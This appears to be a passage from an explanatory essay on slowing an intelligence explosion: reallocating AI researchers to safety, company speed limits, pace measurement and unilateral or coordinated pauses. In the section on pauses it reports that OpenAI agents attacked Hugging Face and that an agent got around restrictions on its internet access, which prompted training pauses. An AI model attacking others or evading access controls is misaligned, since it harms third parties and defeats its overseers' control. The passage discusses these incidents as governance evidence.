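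Early work is also limited because researchers can't test safety measures on systems that don't exist yet, and the first superintelligence may differ greatly from today's models. Institutions are a safer focus for early work because people can set them up without knowing the technical details. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some arrangements are possible only in advance. For example, companies and countries might agree to share power while nobody knows who will have it, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

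Competition is less of an obstacle to preparation than to any form of delay. Preparation costs money and takes good researchers away from other work, but a company can prepare while it keeps improving its models.

### Spending a lead on safety

Once AI does the research, a company has to decide how to divide its AI workers between capability and safety. Moving half of them to safety slows capability research by much less than half, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the pace falls by 19 percent with the median returns to parallel labour. If the company also moves half of its experiment chips, the simulation implies that capability research slows by about a third.

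In the worked example, superintelligence would then arrive after about nine months instead of six, and the safety work would be ready first. Most of this benefit would come from the slower capability research, because additional AI workers can shorten only 1.8 of the 7.8 months of safety work. The other six months are fixed.

Whether a company can wait for its safety work and still be first to superintelligence depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose a rival reaches full automation three months after the leader and, like the leader, then needs six months to reach superintelligence. The rival gets there in month nine, so the leader has time to wait. If the rival is only one month behind, it gets there in month seven, before the leader's safety work is ready.

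The leader can also suddenly lose its lead if somebody steals its model. Even if it keeps the lead, the rival will still build superintelligence in month nine, so the leader's caution does limited good unless it shares its safety methods and the rival uses them. Christiano wants developers to share evidence about risks and about how well their safety measures work, and to develop common standards. Sharing safety methods could also reveal some capability research, but much less than sharing the model would.

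### Limits on the pace

Eth and Davidson suggest in their Forethought paper that companies set a maximum pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, and promise not to exceed it without proper precautions. These would include strong security against theft, measures to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for the most important decisions. In the worked example, a fivefold speed-up would leave safety researchers more than two months to spare.

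Ord lists several other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. He leaves open whether companies or legislators should impose them.

A speed limit depends on accurate measurement of speed. Even with access to internal data, METR produced estimates for Anthropic that ranged from a modest acceleration to almost a tripling, depending on the method. A company near its limit would have a strong incentive to favor the lowest estimate. Measurement also takes time. If a company measured its pace over three months and found that it had been moving ten times as fast as before, it would already have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Eth and Davidson therefore want companies to test each new system's research ability before using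 it widely, and to treat a pace close to the limit as a warning.

The limit would also have to cover what happens inside a company, because a software explosion could be over before the company released anything. According to a passage that a reader quotes below Christiano's statement, OpenAI has told California's attorney general that the company's safety committee can require safety measures, up to and including stopping a release. Another reader objects that most of the danger comes from training and internal use. The committee's power to require safety measures might cover those too, but the quoted passage doesn't make that clear.

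A company that suspects a rival of secretly going faster than an agreed limit has a strong reason to do the same, so competitors would be more willing to accept a limit if they could see that others were keeping to it. Eth and Davidson think that reporting software progress to trusted outsiders would help with this and also give early warning.

### Pauses

Carlsmith treats restraint as a necessary part of AI safety even if automated alignment research succeeds. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists three factors that safe development depends on: progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and restraint. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He doubts that the world could sustain a long global pause, so he puts a lot of hope in automated research, but he thinks even a little extra time in the middle of an intelligence explosion would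 be extremely valuable.

Companies can pause alone, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer after its agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop despite competition. But they followed specific failures, which are easier to act on than a general worry that research is moving too fast.

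A lasting slowdown would need wider agreement. Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down, and expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, be able to check on one another, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but that took decades, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

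Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone mainly changes which company leads. This is partly a convenient argument for a company that would rather not stop, and it is least convincing for a short pause by a company with a clear lead. In the worked example, two months would be enough. The argument is more convincing for a long pause, or when several companies are close together.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but hosting them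 doesn't require either company to slow down. The other two proposals, which would slow them down, still depend on competitors and governments.

A pause also has to stop the right activities. Freezing the supply of chips would not be enough, because software could keep improving on the existing ones. Stopping too much can waste the pause, because a company that shuts down its best models completely can't use them for safety research either. In the worked example, a two-month shutdown still lets safety work get ahead of capability if people can continue the slow part of that work without the models. If the slow part is watching the models in use, it stops too, and capability is still almost eight weeks ahead when the company switches them back on.
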